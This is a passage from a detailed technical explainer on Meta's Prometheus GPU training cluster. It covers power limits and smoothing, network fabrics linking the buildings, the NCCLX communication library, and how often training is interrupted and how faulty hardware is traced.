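Occasional readings above the budget are safe because circuit breakers react to the length of an overload as well as its size. A panel may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but a 40% overload for only one minute. A main switchboard may cut the power after one minute of a 15% overload. The racks on a switchboard also peak milliseconds apart, even in synchronous training, which slightly lowers their combined maximum.

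Meta uses short power peaks more deliberately with AMD's MI350X GPUs. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's hardware lets a 1,000-watt GPU module average up to 1,360 watts for 50 milliseconds, but the module must average no more than 1,000 watts over a full second. This made training Meta's recommendation models 3% to 6% faster, because these models alternate between heavy arithmetic and lighter work. A language model with longer stretches of heavy arithmetic would probably gain less.

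### Why does the power use of a whole site jump?

In an ordinary data center, thousands of servers handle unrelated requests, so a rise in one server's power use tends to cancel out a fall in another's. In synchronous training, the GPUs all calculate at the same time and then exchange results. Software can carry out part of the exchange during the calculation, but the GPUs mostly wait during the rest, so their power use drops simultaneously. If 83,000 GPUs each fell from 1,020 watts to 300, the site's load would drop by about 60 megawatts, then jump back when the next calculation began.

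Meta had faced this problem before Prometheus. TweakTown, a technology news site, linked power swings of up to tens of megawatts to the training of the largest Llama 3 model. At Prometheus, tens of thousands of GPUs switching on or off together when a job starts or ends can also cause surges that overload the power equipment, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian report based on an article in The Register.

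Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. Generators speed up when demand drops suddenly and slow down when it jumps, which disturbs the frequency of the supply. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centers on PJM's grid shed 3 gigawatts of load within seconds in 2026. That was a loss of load rather than a swing between training steps, and a 60-megawatt swing is a fiftieth of the size, but swings from many large clusters on one grid could add up to a more serious disturbance. For an isolated gas plant like those beside the tents, 60 megawatts would be nearly a third of its output.

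The swings also damage equipment inside data centers. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (The Star, 2026) reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected.

### Filling the gaps with useless work

Meta gives the GPUs meaningless calculations to do while they wait. A small program runs on every GPU alongside the training job and can draw up to 800 watts, which fills most of the dip in power.

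The engineers chose to run the program all the time and have it yield the GPU when the training job needs it. They had first considered starting it only when it was needed. Doing that from within the training job would have required large changes to PyTorch, the software on which Meta builds its models, and power sensors were too slow to start and stop the program in time.

The program measures how long its own instructions take. If they take longer than usual, the training job must be using the same part of the chip, so the program stops using that part. The program works only with numbers it generates inside the processor, so it doesn't compete with the training job for memory. Engineers can turn it on with a single setting.

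Ardestani and colleagues found that the program completely removed the training pulses in a test on a region-wide training cluster and slowed jobs by less than 3%. The test covered swings during training, and the program may be less useful when a job crashes or ends, particularly if the program stops with the job.

These calculations use electricity but produce nothing. Ardestani and colleagues don't report how much electricity the calculations use. As a rough estimate, if GPUs would otherwise wait for a tenth of each step, filling that time at 800 watts would take an average of 80 watts per GPU, or 6.6 megawatts for the whole cluster. The extra power would be somewhat lower, because a waiting GPU also draws some power. Over a year of constant training, 6.6 megawatts comes to 58,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $3.5 million at $60 per megawatt-hour.

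The slowdown could easily be more expensive. Losing 3% of the cluster's work is like losing about 2,500 GPUs, which would cost $150 million at Cleanview's price. It would also cancel the gain from raising the power limit to 1,020 watts. The useless calculations don't reduce the number of GPUs that fit, however, because the supply has to be large enough for the peaks anyway.

Batteries could do the same job with much less waste, by charging while the GPUs wait and discharging when they start again. In *Spiky AI Loads Are Forcing a Rethink of Data Center Power* (Larson, 2026), Brad Witter of Generac, a maker of backup power equipment, recommends combining batteries with grid-forming inverters. These are electronics that hold the voltage and frequency steady themselves instead of following the grid. Generac stands to profit from this advice, but Meta's gas plants already have batteries. The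 software is more attractive in older halls, where it needs no new equipment.

### Dimmer

A fixed power limit has to be low enough for peak demand, so it leaves power unused the rest of the time. Meta built a control program called Dimmer to use some of that power. GPUs can run at a higher limit most of the time, and Dimmer reduces their power when a switchboard or panel gets too close to its maximum. Older systems were mainly for emergencies. They cut power sharply or stopped jobs, which could send a training run back to its last checkpoint.

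Dimmer works as follows:

1. It records the power that each switchboard or panel carries every second and averages the readings over seven seconds, so that a brief spike has little effect.
2. When the average approaches 97% of the maximum, it calculates how many watts it needs to recover.
3. It sorts the servers on that switchboard or panel by the size of the job they are running. Large training jobs have priority, so it turns down the small ones first.
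4. It sets the same lower limit for all the GPUs in a group, in steps of 10 watts, and continues to the next group only if it needs to recover more.
5. After a set time, it restores the normal limits if the load has fallen.

Spreading the cut evenly matters because the whole job has to wait for stragglers. Suppose a panel feeds 108 GPUs that all belong to one job, and Dimmer has to recover 5.4 kilowatts. Taking 50 watts from each GPU would slow them all slightly. Taking 540 watts from each of ten GPUs would recover the same amount, but those ten would become very slow and delay the entire job. When Ardestani and colleagues lowered the power limit of one server in a job, the other servers' power use also fell because they were waiting for it.

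Dimmer also has to act before a circuit breaker trips. Readings usually arrive within about a second, though a few take up to 4.5 seconds. Dimmer then calculates new limits in a few milliseconds, and the servers apply them in less than a second. Even with the slowest readings and a full seven seconds of averaging, the process takes about 13 seconds, while a main switchboard can carry a 20% overload for around 45 seconds. If Dimmer fails, the servers stop receiving its regular signal and return to a safe limit on their own.

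The engineers tested Dimmer by lowering the maximum power for one part of the power supply by 22% and starting a demanding, high-priority job on some of the servers it feeds. Dimmer lowered the power limits of the GPUs running low-priority jobs to the minimum permitted, which cut the average power of those servers by about 7%. The demanding job lasted one minute, but the low-priority GPUs stayed at the lower limit for another six minutes before returning to 1,020 watts.

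The test is good evidence that Dimmer can respond to an overload, but it also showed two weaknesses. The low-priority jobs ran slowly for much longer than necessary, and their power could not be cut any further, so a larger overload would have forced Dimmer to slow the high-priority job too. The same would happen if one training job filled the whole cluster, since there would be no smaller jobs to slow instead.

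Ardestani and colleagues attribute about 2% more cluster throughput to Dimmer, 10% to the 960-watt plan, and another 2% to the rise to 1,020 watts, for a total of about 14% more than with every GPU at 1,200 watts. The 10% comes from projections, and the overload test doesn't measure the 2% for Dimmer. The total also appears to leave out the throughput lost to smoothing the power swings, which could be as much as 3%.

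Meta could gain more by changing where jobs run. Its scheduling software currently places jobs based on the network layout and ignores the power supply layout, so several demanding jobs can share one switchboard while another has spare power. Ardestani and colleagues ask other researchers to help design a scheduler that accounts for both layouts. The calculation is hard because the best power limit for each GPU depends on where every job runs, and one slow server can hold back a whole job.

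## How do GPUs in separate buildings work as one machine?

GPUs in different buildings can share a training job because most of their traffic stays within a building. Meta keeps the GPUs that communicate most often close together, so only the less frequent exchanges travel between buildings. Lee and colleagues describe the buildings as joined by "miles of fiber and functioning as a single machine". Meta said in 2025 that the whole infrastructure should function as "one gigantic GPU" for the model. Software can treat the GPUs that way, but the delays between them vary widely. In the network that Meta used for Llama 4, a message to a GPU in another building took 30 times as long as one to a GPU in the same rack.

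### Following one exchange through the network

The back-end network consists of switches joined by optical fiber. A switch receives packets, which are small blocks of data with an address attached, and forwards each one toward its destination. Suppose two data-parallel replicas in different buildings have reached the end of a step and need to average their gradients. The data takes this route:

1. The GPUs in each NVLink domain finish their own exchanges over NVLink, so that each one has the gradients for its share of the model.
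2. Each GPU sends its gradients through its two network cards to a rack switch, which serves the GPUs in that rack.
3. The rack switch forwards the packets to a fabric switch, which connects many racks.
4. The fabric switch forwards them to a spine switch, which connects groups of racks across the building.
5. The spine switch forwards them to backend aggregation (BAG), the top layer, which joins buildings and regions. In the other building, the packets come down through the same layers in reverse.

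Packets travel up only as many layers of switches as it takes to reach their destination. For example, two GPUs in neighboring racks can communicate through a fabric switch without using the layers above it.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) gives the delays in the Llama 4 network, which had a slightly different design: the top switches of each building connected directly to those of the others. The table also shows the kind of traffic that usually travels each distance. A zone is a group of racks within a building.

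| Where the other GPU is | Delay (same rack = 1) | Typical traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 | Tensor parallelism |
| Another rack in the same zone | 7 | Expert and pipeline parallelism |
| Another zone in the same building | 15 | Pipeline parallelism |
| Another building | 30 | Averaging gradients between replicas |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because its exchanges are the most frequent. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, so each GPU exchanges data only with the ones before and after it. It can often work on another piece of data while it waits.

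Gradient averaging can span the longest distances because it happens rarely. Suppose tensor parallelism needs 200 exchanges for each batch of data, and the GPUs process 50 batches in a step. An extra delay of 0.1 milliseconds on each of those 10,000 exchanges would add a second to a 20-second step. Averaging the gradients might take a few dozen rounds of messages at the end of the step, so the same delay would add only a few milliseconds.

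The volume of data is large, but software can send much of it while the GPUs are still computing. GPUs calculate the gradients for a model's last layers first, so they can start sending those while still working on the earlier layers.

### How does a scheduled fabric avoid congestion?

Engineers call the mesh of switches that joins the racks a fabric. An ordinary Ethernet fabric sends all the packets of one transfer along the same path so that they arrive in order. This works well for web traffic, because its many small transfers spread evenly across the links. AI training produces a small number of very large transfers, and two of them can end up on the same link while the one beside it is idle. Converge Digest reports that Meta designed its own fabric partly to handle these large transfers, known as "elephant flows".

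That fabric is the Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF), in which data waits at the edge of the network until the destination has room. The switch next to the sending GPU keeps a separate queue for each destination. It requests permission to send, and the destination's switch replies with credits, each good for a certain amount of data. The first switch then spreads the data over all the available paths, and the destination's switch puts it back in order. In slides from a 2025 conference talk, Meta calls the resulting load balancing "near-optimal".

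Suppose three GPUs each have data to send at 800 gigabits a second to a fourth, which can receive only 800. Without credits, 2,400 gigabits a second would converge on one port, and the excess would fill the switches along the way and delay other traffic. Credits limit each sender to about 267 gigabits a second, and the rest of its data waits in the first switch without delaying other traffic.

The disadvantage is that data can't leave until a request has crossed the fabric and a credit has come back. This round trip takes little time within a building but more over long distances. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) reports that DSF can connect up to 18,432 GPUs, or 256 NVLink domains, with enough capacity for all of them to send at full speed at once. Meta has used it for clusters that fill entire buildings.

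### The Non-Scheduled Fabric

Meta's other main design, the Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF), has no credits. Packets leave immediately, and the switches use adaptive routing, which steers traffic toward less busy paths. The switches have shallow buffers, meaning little memory for packets that have to wait. This keeps delays short, but leaves less room for a sudden burst of traffic to one destination. Packets that take different paths can arrive out of order, and the network cards have to handle that instead of the switches.

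In October 2025, Meta called its Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF) a "foundational building block" for gigawatt-scale clusters like Prometheus. Four months later, it wrote that Backend Aggregation (BAG) was connecting Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF) and NSF networks, so Prometheus probably contains both types of fabric.

The February post uses five buildings in its example of DSF. The cluster of 83,000 GB200s that Ardestani and colleagues describe also fills five buildings, each with about 16,600 GPUs, few enough for a single DSF fabric. Meta's older cluster of 129,000 H100s had almost 26,000 per building, too many for one fabric. The example may therefore be based on the GB200 cluster, but the match could be a coincidence.

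### Does Prometheus use the Flattened Planar Fabric?

In October 2026, Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) introduced a third design, the Flattened Planar Fabric (FPF), in *OCP Summit 2026*. FPF is a multiplane network, in which every GPU connects to several separate networks, or planes, that run side by side. In the multiplane network that Oracle runs in its own data centers, traffic shifts automatically to the other planes when one fails, according to Oracle's *Introduction*. If one of four planes failed, a GPU would lose a quarter of its bandwidth but stay connected.

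Planes can also reduce the number of switch layers, which may be why Meta calls the fabric "flattened". Meta's newest switch has 128 ports of 800 gigabits a second. If every GPU must be able to send at full speed, two layers of switches with *k* ports each can connect at most

$$\text{GPUs} = \frac{k^2}{2}$$

With 128 ports per switch, two layers can connect 8,192 GPUs. If engineers divide each port into four slower ones, the switch has 512 ports of 200 gigabits, and two layers can connect 131,072 GPUs. Each GPU then needs four planes to get its full 800 gigabits. Meta may divide the ports differently, but Oracle says its multiplane clusters can also reach 131,072 GPUs. With fewer layers, packets pass through fewer switches, which would help explain the lower latency that Sunkad and Baldonado mention.

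It is unclear whether any of Prometheus uses FPF. Sunkad and Baldonado say that their networking innovations "directly support" Muse Wonder, which Meta trained on Prometheus. But they say this of a long list of projects, including a network for Meta's own AI chips and a new industry standard, so the remark is weak evidence about any one of them. Only a week after announcing FPF, Meta reported that the first phase of Prometheus was complete, so it had probably installed that phase's network before FPF was ready. FPF is more likely to appear in later phases, perhaps with the Vera Rubin systems.

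### Joining the buildings

BAG connects the fabrics in separate buildings, whatever their type. Meta places groups of BAG switches at several points, and each group serves the fabrics near it. The groups connect to each other over longer links, including some between regions. Meta says the capacity between each pair of regions is 16 to 48 petabits per second.

A petabit is a million gigabits, so carrying 16 petabits a second would take 20,000 links of 800 gigabits a second, and carrying 48 would take 60,000. Meta builds the BAG layer from large modular switches with up to 432 ports of that speed. Each region would need at least 47 switches for 16 petabits a second and at least 139 for 48, not counting the ports that face the buildings.

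Meta connects BAG switches in different regions in one of two ways. In a planar connection, each switch connects only to its counterpart in the other region. In a spread connection, each switch connects to several switches in the other region.

Suppose two regions have four BAG switches each, and one switch in the first region fails. In both the planar and spread layouts, the regions lose a quarter of the capacity between them. In the planar layout, the failed switch's counterpart in the second region loses all its links to the first, so it can't forward packets there. In the spread layout, each of the four switches in the second region loses a quarter of its links to the first but can still forward traffic. The planar layout is easier to manage, and Meta chooses between the two based on the size of the site and how much fiber is available.

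After a partial failure, some routes have more capacity than others, so the switches divide traffic in proportion to each route's capacity. If one route has ten working links, another has five, and there is enough traffic to fill twelve, an equal split would put six links' worth on each route and overload the second. A proportional split puts eight on the first and four on the second, which both can carry. Operators can also take an entire BAG plane out of use while they repair it, to avoid sending packets into a dead end.

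### How much data can leave a building?

Meta doesn't give BAG enough capacity for every GPU to send data to another building at full speed at once. Oversubscription is the ratio of the bandwidth entering a network layer from below to the bandwidth leaving it upward. This ratio is typically about 4.5 to 1 between Meta's fabrics and BAG, and 4.98 to 1 in Meta's NSF example.

For the cluster of 83,000 GPUs, each with 800 gigabits a second, the calculation is:

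$$\frac{83{,}000 \times 800\ \text{Gbps}}{4.5} \approx \frac{66\ \text{Pbps}}{4.5} \approx 15\ \text{Pbps}$$

The GPUs can send 66 petabits a second into their fabrics, but only about 15 petabits a second can continue to BAG, or 178 gigabits (22 gigabytes) a second per GPU. That total is close to the 16 petabits a second at the low end of Meta's range for a pair of regions.

The Llama 4 network had a lower ratio of 2.8 to 1, down from 7 to 1 in the Llama 3 network. If its H100s had the usual 400 gigabits a second each, each one's share of the bandwidth between buildings was 143 gigabits a second. A GB200 in Prometheus gets about 25% more, but Meta expected it to do 2.4 times as much work as an H100. Relative to its computing power, Prometheus therefore has about half as much bandwidth between buildings as the Llama 4 network.

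Meta can probably tolerate this because it needs to send so little data between buildings. If each group of 72 GPUs holds a copy of a 400-billion-parameter model, each GPU's 22 gigabytes of gradient traffic takes 0.22 seconds at full speed. It would take one second if all of that data had to leave the building. The extra 0.8 seconds would lengthen a 20-second training step by 4%, unless software overlapped some of the transfer with computation.

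Most of the data can stay inside each building. One method arranges the replicas in a ring, where each sends data only to the next. A building with 16,600 GPUs would hold about 230 of these 72-GPU replicas, and only the last one would have to send data to another building.

Long rings are slow because every round of messages adds a delay, and a ring of *N* replicas needs 2(*N* − 1) rounds. A ring of all the replicas in the 83,000-GPU cluster would need about 2,300. Si and colleagues use a ring to average gradients between groups of about 4,000 GPUs. A job on 100,000 GPUs has only about 25 such groups, so the ring needs 48 rounds.

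When many GPUs have to collect data from one another, the software uses recursive doubling, in which GPUs swap data in pairs and the amount doubles each round. Suppose there are eight GPUs, four in each of two buildings. Each starts with one gigabyte and needs all eight. Each GPU receives one gigabyte in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, so they all have the full eight after only three rounds.

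The order in which GPUs swap data with their partners greatly affects how much they send between buildings. Each GPU sends four gigabytes between buildings if it swaps with its partner in the other building last, but only one if it does so first. Si and colleagues tried starting with the nearest partners, starting with the farthest, and a mixture of the two, and found that starting with the farthest worked best on their oversubscribed network.

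### Why do long links need deep buffers?

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes half a millisecond to cover 100 kilometers and a full millisecond to go there and back. In that millisecond, an 800-gigabit link carries 100 megabytes:

$$\text{data in flight} = 800\ \text{Gbps} \times 1\ \text{ms} = 0.8\ \text{gigabits} = 100\ \text{megabytes}$$

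Meta's network uses priority flow control, in which a switch whose buffer is filling up signals the sender to pause. The signal takes half a millisecond to reach the sender, and data already in the fiber keeps arriving at the switch for another half millisecond after that. The switch therefore needs about 100 megabytes of free memory for each link with this delay, or it will lose packets.

The main optical parts in Meta's data centers work over distances of up to 3 kilometers. To cut costs, Meta introduced a type in October 2025 that reaches 500 meters, which is far enough for most connections inside a data center. Meta's longest links between data centers are over 2,000 kilometers.

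| Length of link | Time there and back | Data in flight at 800 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 500 meters | 5 microseconds | 0.5 megabytes |
| 3 kilometers | 30 microseconds | 3 megabytes |
| 100 kilometers | 1 millisecond | 100 megabytes |
| 2,000 kilometers | 20 milliseconds | 2,000 megabytes |

A BAG switch with 100-kilometer links on all 432 ports would need 43 gigabytes of buffer memory, so Meta uses deep-buffer switches for BAG. NSF switches have shallow buffers and can't handle long links, so Meta keeps them close to the nearest BAG switches.

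### What does NCCLX change?

NVIDIA's software library, NCCL, carries out exchanges between GPUs, such as averaging gradients. Meta found that it worked poorly over long distances and developed its own version, NCCLX, for Llama 4.

The main problem was copying. In NCCL's usual method, a GPU copies data from its working memory into a separate buffer, and the network card sends it from there. The receiving GPU then copies the data out of its own buffer. This copying occupies parts of the GPU that could be doing arithmetic. It also breaks the data into small chunks, which Si and colleagues put at 128 to 512 kilobytes for one common type of transfer.

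Small chunks are inefficient on long links. A 400-gigabit-per-second network card can send a 512-kilobyte chunk in about 10 microseconds. If it then had to wait 30 microseconds for a reply over a 3-kilometer link, it would be idle three quarters of the time. NCCL can reduce the idle time by sending more chunks before the first reply arrives, but longer links require more chunks in transit and therefore more buffer memory.

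NCCLX sends data directly from the working memory of one GPU to that of another. A CPU manages the transfer, so the GPU can keep computing. For medium-sized transfers, Si and colleagues measured speedups of 1.09 to 2.7 times over the copying method. A direct-transfer mode in NVIDIA's library was about equally fast, but Meta couldn't use it in production because it didn't work well with PyTorch's memory management.

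Meta's engineers found that direct transfers alone performed poorly. The old method's small chunks had limited how much data entered the network at once, and without that limit the switches filled up. The engineers made NCCLX divide each message into segments and limit how many could be in transit at once, with higher limits for more distant GPUs because longer links hold more data. Together with better load balancing and changes to the switches' settings, this reduced the backlog in the switches to about a tenth of what it had been in Llama 3 training.

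Another feature lets GPUs start calculating with the first pieces of data while the rest are still arriving. In a test of tensor parallelism on a single server, this reduced total time by 36%. Meta's scheduling software places the parts of a job that communicate most on nearby machines.

NCCLX shortened training steps for Llama 4 by up to 12%. It also made start-up as much as 11 times faster for jobs on 96,000 GPUs. During start-up, the software sets up communication between all the GPUs, which it has to repeat whenever a job restarts from the beginning. Both figures are the best results that Si and colleagues report, so typical gains are presumably smaller. Prometheus also has different GPUs and a different network, and a faster network could make the gains larger or smaller. NCCLX can also keep averaging gradients when some of the GPUs fail.

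### How far apart can the buildings be?

Other companies are trying to train models across several sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters with more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect multiple sites. In November 2026, DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* described how the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two data centers 83 kilometers apart into one AI cluster. DriveNets supplied the network and is advertising it, but the distance is plausible because a signal needs only about 0.8 milliseconds to go there and back.

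Delay alone would not prevent training at much greater distances if only gradients travelled between sites. At 2,000 kilometers, a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, or 0.1% of a 20-second step, so a few dozen round trips would take less than a second. Tensor parallelism would be impractical at that distance, because 10,000 exchanges with a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds each would add 100 seconds to every step.

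Congestion and lost packets are harder to handle. Meta says limited power often forces it to spread GPUs over large distances, which makes adaptive routing harder because more packets are in flight and more can arrive out of order. Meta's GPUs normally communicate using RoCE, a protocol that lets network cards write directly to the memory of other machines over Ethernet. Standard RoCE is designed for packets that arrive in order, and it relies on switches to pause traffic before they drop any.

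*MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring et al., 2026), which Meta published in August 2026, describes a replacement for standard RoCE designed for networks of a million GPUs. Packets can arrive in any order because each one includes the memory address where its data belongs. The network card spreads packets over many paths, measures the delay and congestion on each, and moves traffic away from any path that fails or slows down. The protocol also tolerates lost packets, so it doesn't need the pauses that require so much buffer memory on long links. It would suit Prometheus well, but Meta published it only two months before reporting that the first phase was complete, so much of that phase may still use standard RoCE.

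Bandwidth would be the other limit if Meta's million "distributed" GPUs were in more than one region. Suppose half were in New Albany and half in another region, with 48 petabits a second between them, the highest figure Meta gives for a pair of regions. Each GPU's share would be 96 gigabits a second, about an eighth of its full network speed. If every GPU had to send its 22 gigabytes of gradients to the other region, the exchange would take 1.8 seconds, or 9% of a 20-second step. A ring or similar method would greatly reduce that time, so running one job across two regions looks feasible, but the network would have to keep half a million GPUs on each side supplied with data without long interruptions.

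Reinforcement learning would be much easier to divide between regions, because the GPUs that generate attempts mainly need a new copy of the model's parameters from time to time. An 800-gigabit-per-second link could send the 800 gigabytes of parameters in a 400-billion-parameter model to another region in about eight seconds, and the network there could then distribute the parameters to the GPUs.

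## How often do training runs break, and how did Meta make that rarer?

A large training job on Prometheus stops many times a day. Lee and colleagues report that the mean time between interruptions (MTBI) during the training of Muse Wonder was about 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would cause an interruption every 5.4 years on average, but a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 28 minutes.

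When Meta began installing the cluster, there were about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews. Over the following year, Meta cut that by 99%, to about 11.

An interruption is any event that stops a training job and sends it back to a checkpoint. A broken GPU can cause one, but so can a loose cable or a software bug. The MTBI is

$$\text{MTBI} = \frac{\text{GPUs in use} \times \text{hours}}{\text{number of interruptions}}$$

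For example, 8,000 GPUs running for a day use 192,000 GPU-hours. If the job stops four times, the MTBI is 48,000 GPU-hours.

### Why do rare failures become constant?

A synchronous job needs all its GPUs, so every GPU adds its own small risk of stopping the rest. If a job uses *N* GPUs with an MTBI of *M* GPU-hours, the average time between interruptions is *M*/*N* hours. If interruptions also strike at random, the probability of running for *t* hours without one is

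$$P = e^{-Nt/M}$$

At an average of one failure per 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100 GPUs has a 95% chance of running for a day without a failure, while a job on 100,000 GPUs has a 12% chance of running for an hour without one.

In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, NVIDIA engineers Hoffman and Smith (2026) call a 0.01% failure rate "a daily guarantee" on more than 10,000 GPUs. If they mean the chance that a GPU fails on a given day, "guarantee" is slightly too strong. Ten thousand GPUs would average one failure a day but have none on about 37% of days.

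Real failures are also less random than the formula assumes, because some machines fail repeatedly. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers. Meta can therefore prevent many interruptions by finding a few bad machines.

### Meta's figures on one scale

The table converts Meta's figures for Prometheus into the same units. The last column shows what each would mean for a job on 100,000 GPUs.

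| | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs | MTBI (GPU-hours) | Time between interruptions on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deployment | 1,000 | 192 | 7 seconds |
| About a year later | 11 | 17,500 | 10 minutes |
| Muse Wonder runs | 4.1 | 47,000 | 28 minutes |
| Since those runs | Under 3.6 | Over 54,000 | 32 minutes |
| Goal | 2 | 96,000 | 58 minutes |

The early figure of 192 GPU-hours can hardly describe one job on 8,000 GPUs. Such a job would have stopped every 86 seconds, and Salpekar and colleagues found that the first training step after a restart can take several minutes. Meta probably added up the interruptions of many smaller jobs. A job on a single group of 72 GPUs would have run for 2.7 hours between interruptions, which is long enough for testing but too short for training a large model.

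Eleven interruptions a day doesn't match an MTBI of 47,000 GPU-hours, which works out at about four a day. ServerNews gives Meta's targets as two interruptions a day and an MTBI of 100,000 GPU-hours, which are almost equivalent. Meta's engineers therefore seem to treat the daily count and the MTBI as one measure in different units, so the 11 and the four most likely cover different periods or different jobs.

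The rate was falling fast, so a count taken a few months before the Muse Wonder runs could easily have been nearly three times as high. The figure of 11 may also include small experiments with new code, while Muse Wonder presumably ran on the best-tested machines.

Other factors are too small to explain the gap. Including or excluding hot spares, the GPUs Meta keeps idle as replacements, changes the MTBI by about an eighth at most. The 47,000 figure also covers reinforcement learning, where a job can continue after losing a GPU that generates attempts. But even if reinforcement learning were never interrupted, it would have to take up 63% of the GPU time to raise the MTBI from 17,500 to 47,000.

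### Weak NVLink connections

According to ServerNews, one of the hardest problems was getting 72 GPUs to work as a unit over NVLink, because the connections are longer and far more numerous than in the eight-GPU H100 systems. Meta counts more than 600,000 connections in the new systems. That figure may cover only part of Prometheus, because each GPU has 18 NVLink ports and, at one connection per port, 600,000 connections would be enough for only about 33,000 GPUs.

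Data crosses these connections as very fast electrical signals. A slightly loose connector or damaged cable can distort the signals until the receiver misreads some of them. If that happens too often, the two ends stop sending data and re-establish the link, adjusting to the condition of the wire. Meanwhile, other GPUs have to wait, and the job stops if the link doesn't recover.

If each connection had to do this only once a year, it would happen about 1,600 times a day across 600,000 connections, or once every 53 seconds. Meta therefore has to find weak connections as well as failed ones.

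NVLink faults are also hard to recognize. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a Meta paper, explains that a GPU often stalls when a link fails, without returning a clear error. Meta's communication software monitors for such stalls and ends the operation after a set time, so engineers can at least see where it stopped.

Meta's decision to split each Catalina system between two racks may have made the problem worse. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) write in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* that Meta expected the two-rack design to be more stable than NVIDIA's single rack, where all the NVLink cables run through a dense copper backplane. The backplane caused trouble at first but improved, while the cables between Meta's racks had their own reliability problems. They report that Meta now buys the standard single-rack layout for its GB300 systems.

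Their article is a polemic against Meta's management and has no failure counts for either layout. The criticism is still plausible, because the two-rack layout needs twice as many NVLink switch chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes most NVLink faults in another developer's GB300 training run to failed switches.

NVLink seems to be a weak point in smaller Blackwell systems too. *From Detection to Recovery* attributes five of the 17 failures (29%) on a 504-GPU cluster to NVLink, compared with 1.7% of faults in older clusters at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. But 17 failures is a small sample, and the researchers counted only faults that NVIDIA's error codes can identify, which inflates NVLink's share.

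### Memory, software and other causes

Meta hasn't published a full list of interruption causes for Prometheus like the ones for its earlier jobs. The table compares the Llama 3 run with the later job on about 32,000 GPUs. The last two columns show each job's total GPU-hours divided by the number of interruptions from each cause. The later job's figures are based on an assumed eight GPUs per server.

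| Cause | Share, Llama 3 | Share, later job | GPU-hours per interruption, Llama 3 | GPU-hours per interruption, later job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35% | 7% | 143,000 | 1,130,000 |
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 17% | 23% | 295,000 | 365,000 |
| Software bug | 13% | 7% | 393,000 | 1,180,000 |
| Network switch or cable | 8% | 5% | 607,000 | 1,570,000 |

(The Llama 3 paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but its own count is 148 out of 419, or 35%.)

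Faulty GPUs became about eight times rarer per GPU-hour. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for particular faults and the "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Memory faults barely declined, and they became the leading cause of failures mainly because other faults became rarer.

This memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is made of chips stacked next to the processor. It can correct small errors, but a larger one may corrupt the calculation, so the job has to stop. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research in which memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on the older A100. Each GPU in Catalina has more than twice the H100's memory. If errors rise with the amount of memory, Meta would need much more reliable chips to keep the error rate per GPU the same.

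Another 18% of the later job's interruptions came from devices on PCIe, the standard connection between parts inside a server. Salpekar and colleagues link a growing number of drive failures to a bug in the drives' software that could suddenly stop a drive from accepting new data.

Network links usually cause fewer interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.057% of the links between GPUs' network cards and their switches fail each month at the Chinese company Alibaba, equivalent to one failure per link every 146 years. With two links per GPU, as in Catalina, that would be one failure every 640,000 GPU-hours, or 7% of the interruptions at an MTBI of 47,000, which agrees well with the 5% to 8% in the table. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour, but this assumes that each link lasts five years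 on average, which is very pessimistic.

Optical links can still stop a training job without breaking permanently. Drew Alduino, a Meta engineer quoted by Converge Digest, argues that operators should measure how often these links drop out, because brief resets can do more harm to training than broken parts.

### How does Meta find the bad machine?

Meta monitors the cluster continuously because one faulty GPU can make thousands of healthy ones appear stuck. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects data from each GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. If a job stops, the tool identifies the data exchange blocking it, then the GPU blocking that exchange.

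If the job is only slow, the tool compares how long each GPU spends in the exchanges. A slow GPU joins last, when the others are already waiting, so its exchanges look unusually short. Suppose 99 GPUs start an exchange, the last one joins five seconds later, and the transfer then takes one second. The healthy GPUs each record six seconds and the slow one records one.

To test the tool, the engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang. The tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time, and the rest of the time it included that server on a short list of suspects. The success rate could be lower in a full-size job, because the test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each and natural faults may be harder to trace than artificial ones.

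Silent data corruption is harder to trace because a GPU returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers found the server by looking up which machine held those parameters. They also wrote a test that makes training repeat exactly, with the same data and order of calculations. Healthy servers should all produce the same result, so any server that doesn't is suspect. Some of these investigations took several days.

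### Stress tests before a rack enters service

Meta also tries to catch bad links before they interrupt a job. ServerNews reports that Meta stress-tests fully assembled racks, a stage the industry calls level 11. Testing a GPU or cable separately can't show whether technicians have connected everything properly, or whether the connections will hold when the whole rack is hot and under load.

Testing under heavy load matters because many weak links fail only occasionally. Suppose a link averages one error a week in normal use. A one-day test would catch it only 13% of the time, but 76% of the time if heavy traffic made errors ten times as frequent. Testing for longer would also help, but the GPUs in a tent cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so each extra day they sit idle is expensive.

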